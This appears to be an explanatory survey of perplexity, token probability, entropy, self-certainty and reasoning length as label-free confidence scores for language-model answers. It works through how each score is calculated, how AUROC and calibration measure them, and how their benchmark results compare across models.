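# Perplexity, token probability and reasoning length as cheap signals of whether a language model has reasoned correctly

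## What a label-free confidence score is and how it is tested

A label-free confidence score estimates whether a language model has answered a question correctly, without using the correct answer. The scores that take the least computation use quantities already available once the model has written its response: the probability it gave to each word, how widely it spread its probability over the alternatives, and how long the response was. Perplexity, the best known of these scores, measures how predictable a text is to a model. Engineers use the scores to decide which answers a person should check and which of several attempts to keep. Researchers also use them as a signal for training models.

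### How a model writes out its reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77.

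Because tokens are sampled at random, the same question can produce a correct response on one run and a wrong one on the next. No step in the generation process checks facts or arithmetic. The probabilities describe which token is likely to follow, and experiments are needed to test whether they also carry information about correctness.

Models do better on many problems when they first write out their working, which is called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wei and colleagues showed this in 2022 for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Researchers who want to examine a trace in detail divide it into reasoning steps, usually at line breaks or sentence ends. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two steps. Jane had 4 apples and ate half of them, and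 the question is how many are left. The first step calculates that she ate 2, and the second subtracts 2 from 4.

A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write a long trace before it answers. One well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gave an existing model problems with checkable answers and required it to write its reasoning first. They rewarded correct final answers in the right format, but did not reward the reasoning itself. Over the training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting, or taking the most common of several sampled answers, raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds to thousands of tokens.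 Training an ordinary model to imitate traces that a reasoning model has already written takes less computation. Most of the models in Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, were trained this way.

A trace sometimes doesn't record how the model reached its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 puzzle-like tasks with rewards for correct answers. They cut its traces short at successive points and measured how probable the final answer already was. On 18 of the tasks, cutting the trace made little difference by the end of training, because the answer was nearly settled before the trace began. A small model could often learn these tasks without any working, so the proportion may be quite different for large models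 on hard mathematics. Still, a score averaged over a whole trace can measure text that had almost no bearing on the answer.

### The problem without an answer key

*Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a label-free score as a function s = S(x, ŷ, f) of the question x, the response ŷ and the model f. The function doesn't use the true answer y. A higher s should mean that ŷ is more likely to be correct, so one flips the sign for perplexity and length, where lower is supposed to be better. The definition also excludes external tools, such as proof checkers, and anything trained on answers that someone has marked right or wrong, such as a second model trained to grade solutions.

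Many signals can serve as a confidence score without labels. Wang and colleagues use the model's internal activations. Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence, or sample many responses and measure how far they agree. Perplexity, token probability and length require less computation than most of these signals, since they need only one response and almost nothing beyond that.

Computing a label-free confidence score requires no graded responses, but testing it requires a large set of them. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors distort the test when they correlate with the score. Using the score to classify responses as correct or incorrect takes a cut-off, which is hard to choose without some graded examples.

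### Flagging, stating a probability and choosing

Suppose a model answers a thousand different questions, once each, and there is time to check a hundred of the answers. The task is then flagging, which means ranking the answers most likely to be wrong first. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half.

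Suppose three correct responses score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each correct response with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct response scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is five out of six, or 0.83. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. An AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that 83% of verdicts would be right, because verdicts depend on a cut-off that someone still has to pick.

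AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling or squaring every number in the example doesn't change it. Devic and colleagues prefer AUROC partly because this makes it usable for quantities like the number of tokens, which have no natural interpretation as a probability.

Some users want a probability. If a system gives answers a confidence of 70%, about 70% of those answers should be correct. Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. It is calculated by grouping responses by stated confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

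A score can have zero calibration error and still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so the calibration error is zero. But every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, and the score gives no indication of which 30 answers are wrong. Devic and colleagues compare this with a score that gives 0.6 to every correct answer and 0.5 to every wrong one. That score separates right from wrong perfectly, yet its calibration error is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43. A third measure, the Brier score, is sensitive to both calibration and separation. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. The score that separates perfectly does slightly better on this measure, with 0.19 against 0.21 for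 the constant 70%.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) includes a benchmark table in which one real score performs much like the constant score. Maximum token probability, the probability of the most likely next token, has an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and a Brier score of 0.25, the same as stating 50% for every answer. Perplexity has a better AUROC, 0.66, but its calibration error is 0.47, compared with 0.20 for maximum token probability. Choosing between the two by calibration error would therefore favor maximum token probability, even though it gives no information about which answers are correct.

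Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. Given a set of graded answers, one can measure how often answers at each score level are correct and use that frequency as the stated probability. Devic and colleagues point out that this moves calibration error towards zero but barely changes AUROC, so it cannot fix a score that ranks answers badly. The adjustment also requires labels.

A confidence score can also be tested by using it to pick one of a model's several attempts at the same question. Selection accuracy is the share of questions on which the chosen attempt is correct. It depends on the model as well as the score. If two of ten attempts are correct, a random pick succeeds 20% of the time and a perfect score always succeeds, but if none are correct, no score can help. A selection accuracy of 60%, for example, therefore means little without the accuracy of a random pick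 from the same attempts.

It also depends on the rule that turns scores into a choice. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe five responses to one question, four of them with the same wrong answer. The correct response scores 2 and each wrong one scores 1, so the score ranks them perfectly. Choosing the top-scoring response gives the right answer. Weighted voting, which adds up the scores behind each answer, picks the wrong answer by 4 to 2. The wrong answer would win the vote however the five scores were shuffled, so we cannot judge the quality of the score from the voting result alone.

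### Why success at flagging may not carry over to choosing

AUROC can measure choosing as well as flagging, provided that both responses in each pair answer the same question. Many evaluations instead pool the responses to all the questions, which changes what AUROC measures. Zhou and colleagues describe two questions with ten responses each. On one question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. On the other, one response is correct and all ten score 0. Pooled AUROC is 0.9 because the score separates the easier question from the harder one. Within either question, AUROC is 0.5 because all ten responses have the same score, so the score can't help choose between them.

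Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation out:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both responses answer the same question. With one response per question, a common design, λ is zero, and the test doesn't measure how well the score chooses between responses to the same question. Sampling many responses per question raises λ only slightly. When Zhou and colleagues tested five models on mathematics and science questions, about 99% of the pairs still came from different questions. One of their scores was the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. It ranked the correct response higher in 80% of all pairs, 80% of pairs from different questions and 58% of pairs from the same question.

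A score based only on problem difficulty, with no information from the trace, can still reach a high pooled AUROC. Bulut tested one on 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, and it reached 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published method in which a classifier, trained on a model's internal activations, predicts success from the first few tokens of a response. At the fourth token, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC within problems was 0.496, which is about chance. Classifiers of this general type can sometimes detect information about the individual attempt. One in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) had a within-question AUROC of about 0.64 to 0.65 on two models, well above chance, though below its pooled figure on every dataset.

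A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to separate right from wrong responses to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a score of 0.95 on every easy question and 0.05 on every hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it is identical for every response to a given question. They found a similar problem in tests across nine models and four sets of questions. Asking a model for a yes-or-no verdict on its own response gave the lowest calibration error of the four methods they tried, 0.005, but ranked only 52% of same-question pairs correctly. Using the probability of a "yes" instead gave a calibration error of 0.030 and ranked 62% correctly. When they used these scores to weight votes among ten responses, the yes-or-no verdict matched ordinary majority voting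 with 10% fewer samples, and the probability of a "yes" matched it with 46% fewer.

Pooled AUROC is still a reasonable measure of flagging. A score that finds the hard questions helps someone decide which of a thousand answers to check, regardless of why it works. But a high pooled AUROC is not evidence that the score can be used to choose between attempts at the same question, or that it has detected an error in a particular piece of reasoning.

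### Why the cheap scores serve as baselines

Better estimates of correctness usually require more computation or labeled data. Sampling ten responses takes roughly ten times the computation of sampling one. Training a judge requires graded solutions, and the judge is a second model that must then run on every response. Asking the model to assess its own work takes much less computation. Taubenfeld and colleagues estimate that it adds about 20 input tokens and one output token, compared with the hundreds of tokens in a typical response. Using token probabilities adds almost no computation, but some commercial services do not release them. Measuring length requires only a visible reasoning trace, and Devic and colleagues argue that length should be a standard baseline for reasoning models because it takes no extra computation and no change to the prompt.

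Comparing a method with a baseline in this sense helps users decide whether its extra computation is worthwhile. In the benchmark from *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a method that samples several responses and counts how many different meanings they express has an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.66 for perplexity. Many users would generate several responses for that improvement, but hardly any would if the method scored 0.68. Without the perplexity figure, they couldn't tell how much the method improves on the simpler score.

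## How token probability, perplexity and entropy are calculated

Every probability-based score is calculated by computing a number for each position in the response and then combining those numbers into one. Papers differ on both steps, often while using the same name for the score, so readers can't compare two figures for "entropy" until they know how each was calculated.

Token probability, perplexity and entropy are all calculated from the model's next-token distribution. At each position, the model computes a raw value, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) distinguishes scores that use only the probability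 of the token the model produced from scores that use the whole distribution.

### Scores from the produced tokens

Suppose a model writes a four-token response, and the tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5 when the model produced them. Each probability already takes into account the question and all the earlier tokens, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole response:

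sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. A higher value means more confidence. The example comes to 0.342, which means that if the model sampled again from the same distributions, it would write exactly these four tokens about 34% of the time. This is different from a 34% chance of being right, because a correct solution can usually be worded in many ways, each with its own, often tiny, probability.

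The product also shrinks with every token whose probability is below 1. If the response continues for four more tokens with the same four probabilities, the sequence probability falls to 0.117, although the model was no less confident at any point. A 1,000-token trace with a probability of 0.9 for every token has a sequence probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Software avoids this by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. In the four-token example, the natural logarithms add up to −1.073. Flipping the sign gives the sequence negative log-likelihood, 1.073. Lower values mean more confidence, and ranking responses from lowest to highest gives the same order as ranking them from most to least probable.

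Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, dealt with the length problem in machine translation and speech recognition. Distributions over long sequences can have higher entropy than distributions over short ones, so they divided each of their uncertainty measures by the number of tokens. In the example, 1.073 divided by four is 0.268. Perplexity is e raised to that power:

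perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

The perplexity is 1.31, and lower values mean more confidence. The eight-token version has the same perplexity because the sum and the length both double. Perplexity also equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.765 here.

The usual interpretation, given in the University of Ottawa's *Perplexity*, is that a perplexity of k means as much surprise, on average, as guessing between k equally likely choices at each step. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when every token has a probability of 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000.

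The idea of counting equivalent choices comes from speech recognition. In 1977, Jelinek and colleagues argued for perplexity as a measure of how hard a recognition task is, and gave counterexamples to using vocabulary size or the number of words that could come next. Vocabulary size is a poor guide because a task with 1,000 words can be easier than recognizing spoken digits if only a few of the words are likely at each point.

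Speech researchers used perplexity to measure how well a model predicted what people said. When perplexity is used as a confidence score, the text being predicted is the model's own output, so a low value means only that the model gave the tokens it generated high probability on average.

### Scores from the whole distribution

The fourth token in the example had a probability of 0.5. Perplexity contains no information about where the other half went. It might all belong to one alternative, or five alternatives might have 0.1 each. The top probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the model has far more options in the second. Token entropy measures this spread:

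token entropy = −Σ q ln q

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and q is the probability of each token. The entropy is 0.69 for the two-way split and 1.50 for the distribution with five alternatives. Lower values mean more confidence. Entropy is lowest, at zero, when one token has all the probability, and highest, at the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. Raising e to the power of the entropy again gives an equivalent number of equally likely choices, which is 2 for the two-way split and about 4.5 for the distribution with five alternatives.

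These entropies are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give entropies in bits, which are 1.00 and 2.16 for the same two distributions. The unit doesn't affect rankings, but a cut-off copied from one paper into another needs converting if the papers use different units.

Entropy and perplexity are both based on average negative log-probabilities. Suppose the model repeatedly draws tokens from the distribution with five alternatives. Half the time it draws the token with probability 0.5, whose negative log-probability is 0.69. The other half it draws one of the tokens with probability 0.1, whose negative log-probability is 2.30. The average is 1.50, which is the entropy. The negative log-probability of a single produced token is therefore a noisy estimate of the entropy at that position.

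According to Malinin and Gales, estimates based on the full distribution are more stable with few samples, while estimates based on the produced tokens are noisier but more sensitive to the particular sequences. That sensitivity could be useful for judging a single response, because perplexity rises when the model draws an unlikely token, whereas the entropy at that position is the same whichever token it draws.

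Maximum token probability is a simpler summary of the distribution. It is the probability of the most likely token, usually averaged over the response. If each token in the example was the most likely at its position, the average is 0.79. Higher values mean the model is more confident.

Using the top probability to detect errors goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which tested it on image and text classifiers. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability separated correct from wrong classifications with an AUROC of 0.97. Yet it averaged 86% on the wrongly classified digits and 91% on random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the probability is misleading at face value but tends to be lower for errors, which is enough to rank predictions. Unlike a digit classifier, whose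 single prediction is its answer, a language model makes a prediction for every token, and many of those tokens affect only the wording.

Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty, which measures how far the distribution lies from a uniform one. At each position it is:

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × q)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score for a response is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution, averaged over all positions. A uniform distribution gives zero, and higher values mean more confidence. Some implementations leave out the V inside the logarithm because this only adds the same constant, ln V, to every score.

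Entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight of 1/V, and most of the vocabulary is very unlikely at any given position. Two invented distributions over a vocabulary of four tokens show how much this can matter:

| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
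| Maximum token probability | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Token entropy (nats) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Self-certainty | 2.42 | 0.90 |

The model is more confident in B as measured by top probability or entropy, but much more confident in A as measured by self-certainty. In A, the model is nearly evenly split between two tokens but has almost ruled out the rest. The top few tokens make up an even smaller share of the average with a real vocabulary, so self-certainty largely measures how firmly the model has ruled out the other tokens. Kang and colleagues chose self-certainty because it best separated correct from incorrect responses in their tests, though the formula alone gives no reason to expect that.

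Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried a divergence from the uniform distribution and found that its results closely tracked those of the top probability. They described it as similar to entropy, which is consistent with taking the divergence in the other direction. That version equals ln V minus the entropy, so it ranks distributions exactly as entropy does and would rank B above A.

### Different calculations under one name

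One of Wang and colleagues' baselines is called perplexity, but its formula differs from the standard one in two ways. It uses the probability of the most likely token at each position instead of the one the model produced, and it averages the negative logarithms without taking the exponential. For the running example, it gives 0.268 instead of 1.31, assuming that each token produced was the most likely one.

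Both definitions give the same AUROC under greedy decoding, which the experiments used. In greedy decoding, the model always produces the most likely token, so the two probabilities are the same. Taking the exponential after averaging never changes the order of responses.

With random sampling, the definitions can diverge. If the model draws a token with probability 0.1 at the fourth position instead of the one with 0.5, standard perplexity rises from 1.31 to 1.96. The version based on the most likely token stays at 0.268, because the distribution at that position hasn't changed.

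Taking the exponential before averaging can change how traces rank. Kang and colleagues also tested a "distributional perplexity", which takes the exponential of the entropy at each position and then averages the results. For example, a trace with entropies of 0 and 2 at its two positions has a lower average entropy than a trace with 1.1 at both (1.0 against 1.1). But its average distributional perplexity is higher (4.2 against 3.0), because the exponential gives more weight to the position with high entropy.

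Entropy can also be calculated over whole responses or final answers instead of the next token. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares token entropy, which needs one response, with predictive entropy, which averages the negative log-probabilities of ten sampled responses. Answer entropy ignores token probabilities and applies the entropy formula to the share of samples that give each final answer. If six of ten samples end in "12" and four in "15", the answer entropy is 0.67 nats. A model that could phrase a solution in many ways can have high token entropy but zero answer entropy, because it reaches the same answer every time.

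Temperature, a sampling setting that divides the logits before the softmax, is another possible source of disagreement. A value below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the distribution with a top probability of 0.5 and five alternatives at 0.1 becomes one with 0.83 and five at 0.03. Software may report the probabilities from before or after this change, depending on the program and its settings, and the choice affects every score in this section.

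### Combining the token scores

Researchers usually take the mean over the response. Maximum token probability uses the arithmetic mean of probabilities, while perplexity is equivalent to using the geometric mean, which a few low values pull down further. The running example has an arithmetic mean of 0.79 and a geometric mean of 0.765. A response with a probability of 0.78 for every token would rank below it by arithmetic mean but above it by geometric mean.

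Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, calculated many of these variants on the same responses. Perplexity, the average negative log-probability and the geometric mean of the probabilities had identical AUROCs in every test. Their AUROCs must match because each measure is a fixed transformation of the others, so a table that lists all three should be read as having one baseline.

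Switching from a mean to a sum is a much bigger change. On competition mathematics problems answered by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average negative log-probability had an AUROC of 0.41, while the sum, calculated from the same token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.91. A sum grows with the length of the response, so it combines confidence with length, and the improvement may have little to do with confidence.

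A third option is minimum token probability, the lowest probability of any token the model produced, which is 0.5 in the running example. The measure is meant to catch a single bad token, which can ruin a solution but is hidden when averaged with hundreds of easy ones. However, the token with the lowest probability may be an unusual word choice rather than an error.

Researchers must also decide which tokens to average over. If a reasoning trace of 1,000 tokens precedes an answer of ten, the answer makes up about 1% of the average. They can average over the answer alone, but the model may give the answer a probability close to 1 after writing out its reasoning, whether or not the answer is correct.

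Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, calculated entropy over the full response and over the answer tokens alone, for three models that reason about images, on three sets of questions. Wrong responses had higher average entropy than correct ones over the full response in all nine combinations of model and question set. The difference over the answer tokens alone was weak or reversed in most combinations.

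The last choice is how much of the vocabulary to include. Many services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro add up the entropy terms for those 20 and ignore the rest. Raghu and Pandev first rescale the 20 probabilities so that they add up to 1, and report the entropy in bits. For the distribution with one token at 0.5 and five at 0.1, the full entropy is 1.50 nats. Keeping only the top two tokens gives 0.58 nats without rescaling and 0.45 nats (0.65 bits) with it.

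Calculating entropy from the 20 most likely tokens loses much less than calculating it from the top two. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro recalculated their entropy scores for one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, from the full vocabulary. The AUROC of the mean, maximum and sum changed by less than 0.01 on all three sets of problems. This should not carry over to self-certainty, because nearly all its terms come from tokens outside the top 20.

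### The weakest step and the fewest steps

Between the single token and the whole trace lies the reasoning step. A weakest-step score gives each step its own score, often the average over its tokens, and uses the lowest as the score of the trace:

weakest-step score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₘ)

Here sⱼ is the score of the j-th step and m is the number of steps. For perplexity and entropy, the weakest step has the highest value, so the minimum becomes a maximum. If the first two tokens of the running example form one step and the last two another, their perplexities are 1.18 and 1.45, so the trace scores 1.45. The argument for this score is that a chain of reasoning fails if any step fails. However, an extra step can only worsen the score or leave it unchanged, which penalizes long traces even when all their steps are sound.

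The approach is common with process reward models, separate models trained to grade each step. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, chose among attempts using the minimum of one such model's step scores, because it worked better than the mean in preliminary tests. For two other kinds of trained grader, they used the score at the final position. Those results don't show which rule suits label-free scores, because a low grade from a trained grader is a prediction that the step is wrong, whereas a low token probability may only mean that the step could have been worded differently.

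Kang and colleagues argue that self-certainty can detect errors even when it is averaged over a whole trace. They compare two traces that solve the same quadratic equation, one of which has a mistake in its first step. In that trace, self-certainty stayed lower in the later steps, although those steps were calculated correctly, so the early mistake also lowered the average. Perplexity showed no such pattern. This is only one example, and many traces with known errors would be needed to show that the effect is general.

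"Minimum step" can therefore mean two unrelated things. The weakest-step score is the lowest score of any step within one trace. The fewest-steps rule picks whichever of several attempts at a question has the fewest steps or tokens, without using probabilities. Suppose one attempt has three steps that score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and another has five steps that all score 0.7. The fewest-steps rule picks the three-step attempt. Picking the attempt with the highest weakest-step score gives the five-step attempt, since 0.7 is higher than 0.4.

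### What access each score requires

Which scores someone can use depends on what the model's provider makes available.

| Score | More confident when | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens or steps | Lower | A token count, or the text for counting steps |
| Sequence probability | Higher | The probability of each produced token |
| Perplexity | Lower | The probability of each produced token |
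| Maximum token probability | Higher | The probability of the likeliest token at each position |
| Token entropy | Lower | The full distribution, or the top 20 tokens as an approximation |
| Self-certainty | Higher | The full distribution |

According to Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, commercial services provide probabilities for at most 20 tokens per position. That is enough to calculate every score in the table except self-certainty, which in practice requires a model that users can run themselves. Under greedy decoding, the probabilities of the produced tokens are also enough to calculate maximum token probability.

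The amount of data varies just as widely. For a 1,000-token response from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000, calculating perplexity takes 1,000 probabilities, calculating entropy from the top 20 tokens takes 20,000, and calculating it from the full distributions takes 100 million. Wang and colleagues found that on difficult tasks with long responses, computing the softmax over the whole vocabulary could take about as long as generating the response. Software can avoid most of this extra time by calculating the score as the model generates the response, since random sampling uses the same probabilities.

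## How well these scores separate right answers from wrong ones

When a model answers each question once, label-free scores often rank right answers above wrong ones only slightly more often than chance. There are large exceptions, which depend on the kind of question, the model and the score.

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues ran a broad early comparison of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, five with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. All seven wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table shows AUROC averaged over the models. The last column is the score that Wang and colleagues proposed, which uses the model's internal activations.

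| Group | Datasets | Maximum token probability | Perplexity | Token entropy | Activation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | 0.650 | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.752 |
| Reasoning | CommonsenseQA, TheoremQA | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 0.545 | 0.548 | 0.549 | 0.639 |
| Understanding | Belebele | 0.583 | 0.587 | 0.590 | 0.650 |

The three probability scores are never more than about 0.01 apart, mostly because of how they are calculated. Under greedy decoding, perplexity and maximum token probability average the same numbers in slightly different ways. Entropy also uses the rest of the distribution, but this adds little when the top probability is close to 1, as it is for most tokens in fluent text. With one alternative token, a top probability of 0.99 gives an entropy of 0.06 nats, and a top probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. All three scores therefore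 depend mainly on the same few uncertain positions, so reporting all three provides little more evidence than reporting one.

An AUROC of 0.65 means that the scores of right and wrong answers overlap a lot. Wang and colleagues also measured the percentage of wrong answers accepted when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of the correct ones. Perplexity accepted 81% of wrong answers in mathematics and 93% in the reasoning group, compared with 95% for a random score.

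The averages also hide big differences between models. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 for Qwen1.5-7B and 0.77 for Qwen2-72B. Size can't fully explain this, because perplexity's AUROC for Llama3-70B was only 0.47 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

### Perplexity on multiple-choice questions

The weakest results in the table come mostly from multiple-choice questions. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, found similarly weak results for two models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.49 to 0.54 for Llama-3-8B. The AUROCs for maximum token probability and entropy were again within about 0.01 of perplexity's.

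Some of the paper's other figures for perplexity are much higher, but they use a different measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. Perplexity gets 0.90 on that measure for Qwen2.5-7B on Belebele when correct answers are the target. Random scores would get about the same result, because the chance level equals the model's accuracy, which was 89.9%.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues' own method is based on the answer options instead of the wording. They cut the trace after each reasoning step, add the words "Final Answer:" and read the probability the model gives to each option. The score is the average probability of the option the model eventually chose, weighted towards later steps. The method takes one extra run of the model per step, usually fewer than ten in total, and generates no new text. Its AUROC was 0.76 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.82 to 0.92 for Llama-3-8B.

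Putting more weight on later steps helped, but the gains leveled off. Yu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that by the last steps, the model is nearly certain of its answer, whether or not that answer is right. Some of the method's advantage could come from question difficulty, since a model may favor the right option from the start on an easy question. The test used only one response per question, so it can't separate this effect from detecting errors in the reasoning. The method also needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply to most open-ended problems.

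Wang and colleagues' activation score did worse here than in their own tests. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, its AUROC was 0.54, against 0.62 in their paper. Perplexity's AUROC was close to 0.5 in both.

### The ceiling set by lucky guesses

Even an excellent confidence score can look poor on a multiple-choice test, because models sometimes guess the right option. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out the highest AUROC that any score could reach. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. The derivation assumes that the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses uniformly among the options on the rest. Then:

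a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

The best possible score would rank every known answer above every wrong answer. But it could not rank lucky guesses above unlucky ones, because the model produces both in the same way. In those pairs, the correct answer has the higher score only half the time. Known answers make up K/a of the correct answers, and lucky guesses make up the remaining (1 − K)c/a, so:

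highest AUROC = K/a + (1 − K)c / (2a)

Gemma-3-12B, for example, had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. K is (0.386 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.181, so known answers make up 47% of the correct answers and lucky guesses 53%. The AUROC ceiling is then 0.470 + 0.265 = 0.735. Althoubi sampled eight responses to each question and used the agreement between them as the score, which had an AUROC of 0.605. That is about 45% of the way from chance (0.5) to the ceiling, compared with about 21% of the way from chance to a perfect score of 1.

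The formula assumes uniform guessing, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a model can always rule out two of the four options and then picks one of the other two at random. Its accuracy is 50%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.83. But every answer is equally likely to be right, so no score can do better than 0.5. Althoubi notes that partial knowledge of this kind lowers the true ceiling. Misconceptions can raise it. If a model's wrong answers all come from firm false beliefs, its correct answers may all come from knowledge rather than luck, and a score could in principle separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

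Lucky guesses explain little of perplexity's poor performance in Yu, Zeng and colleagues' tests. The ceilings below come from applying the formula to the accuracies they report, with c = 0.2 for CommonsenseQA, which has five options, and 0.25 for the others.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Ceiling | Perplexity | Per-step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 70.6% | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
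| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 80.7% | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Belebele | 89.9% | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 87.6% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 61.1% | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 74.4% | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, Belebele | 89.4% | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.2% | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

The ceiling on separation matters most when accuracy is close to the guessing rate. These models are well above that rate, and the per-step score separated right answers from wrong ones much better on the same responses. So perplexity must be missing information, in part because it averages over wording that has little to do with the answer.

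### Mathematics and other open-ended questions

When a question has no list of options, the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero and the ceiling is close to 1. The scores tend to perform better on such questions, but much less consistently than you would expect from the 2024 averages.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared nine scores calculated from token probabilities. They are the mean, maximum and sum of the token entropies, the same three summaries of the negative log-probabilities, perplexity, the geometric mean of the token probabilities and the minimum token probability. Only six of the nine can rank responses differently, since the last three are transformations of others on the list. These are the AUROCs of three of the scores on MATH, a set of competition problems:

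| Model | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Summed negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

On the same problems, perplexity ranges from very useful to worse than chance depending on the model, and it performs very differently even between the two Qwen3 models. Its average AUROC over the eight models is 0.61 on MATH, 0.68 on GSM8K (school word problems) and 0.75 on OlympiadBench (harder mathematics and physics problems).

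The lowest AUROC is 0.33, for gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K, which means wrong answers usually had lower perplexity than right ones. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.67, but knowing to do so requires graded answers from that model on similar problems.

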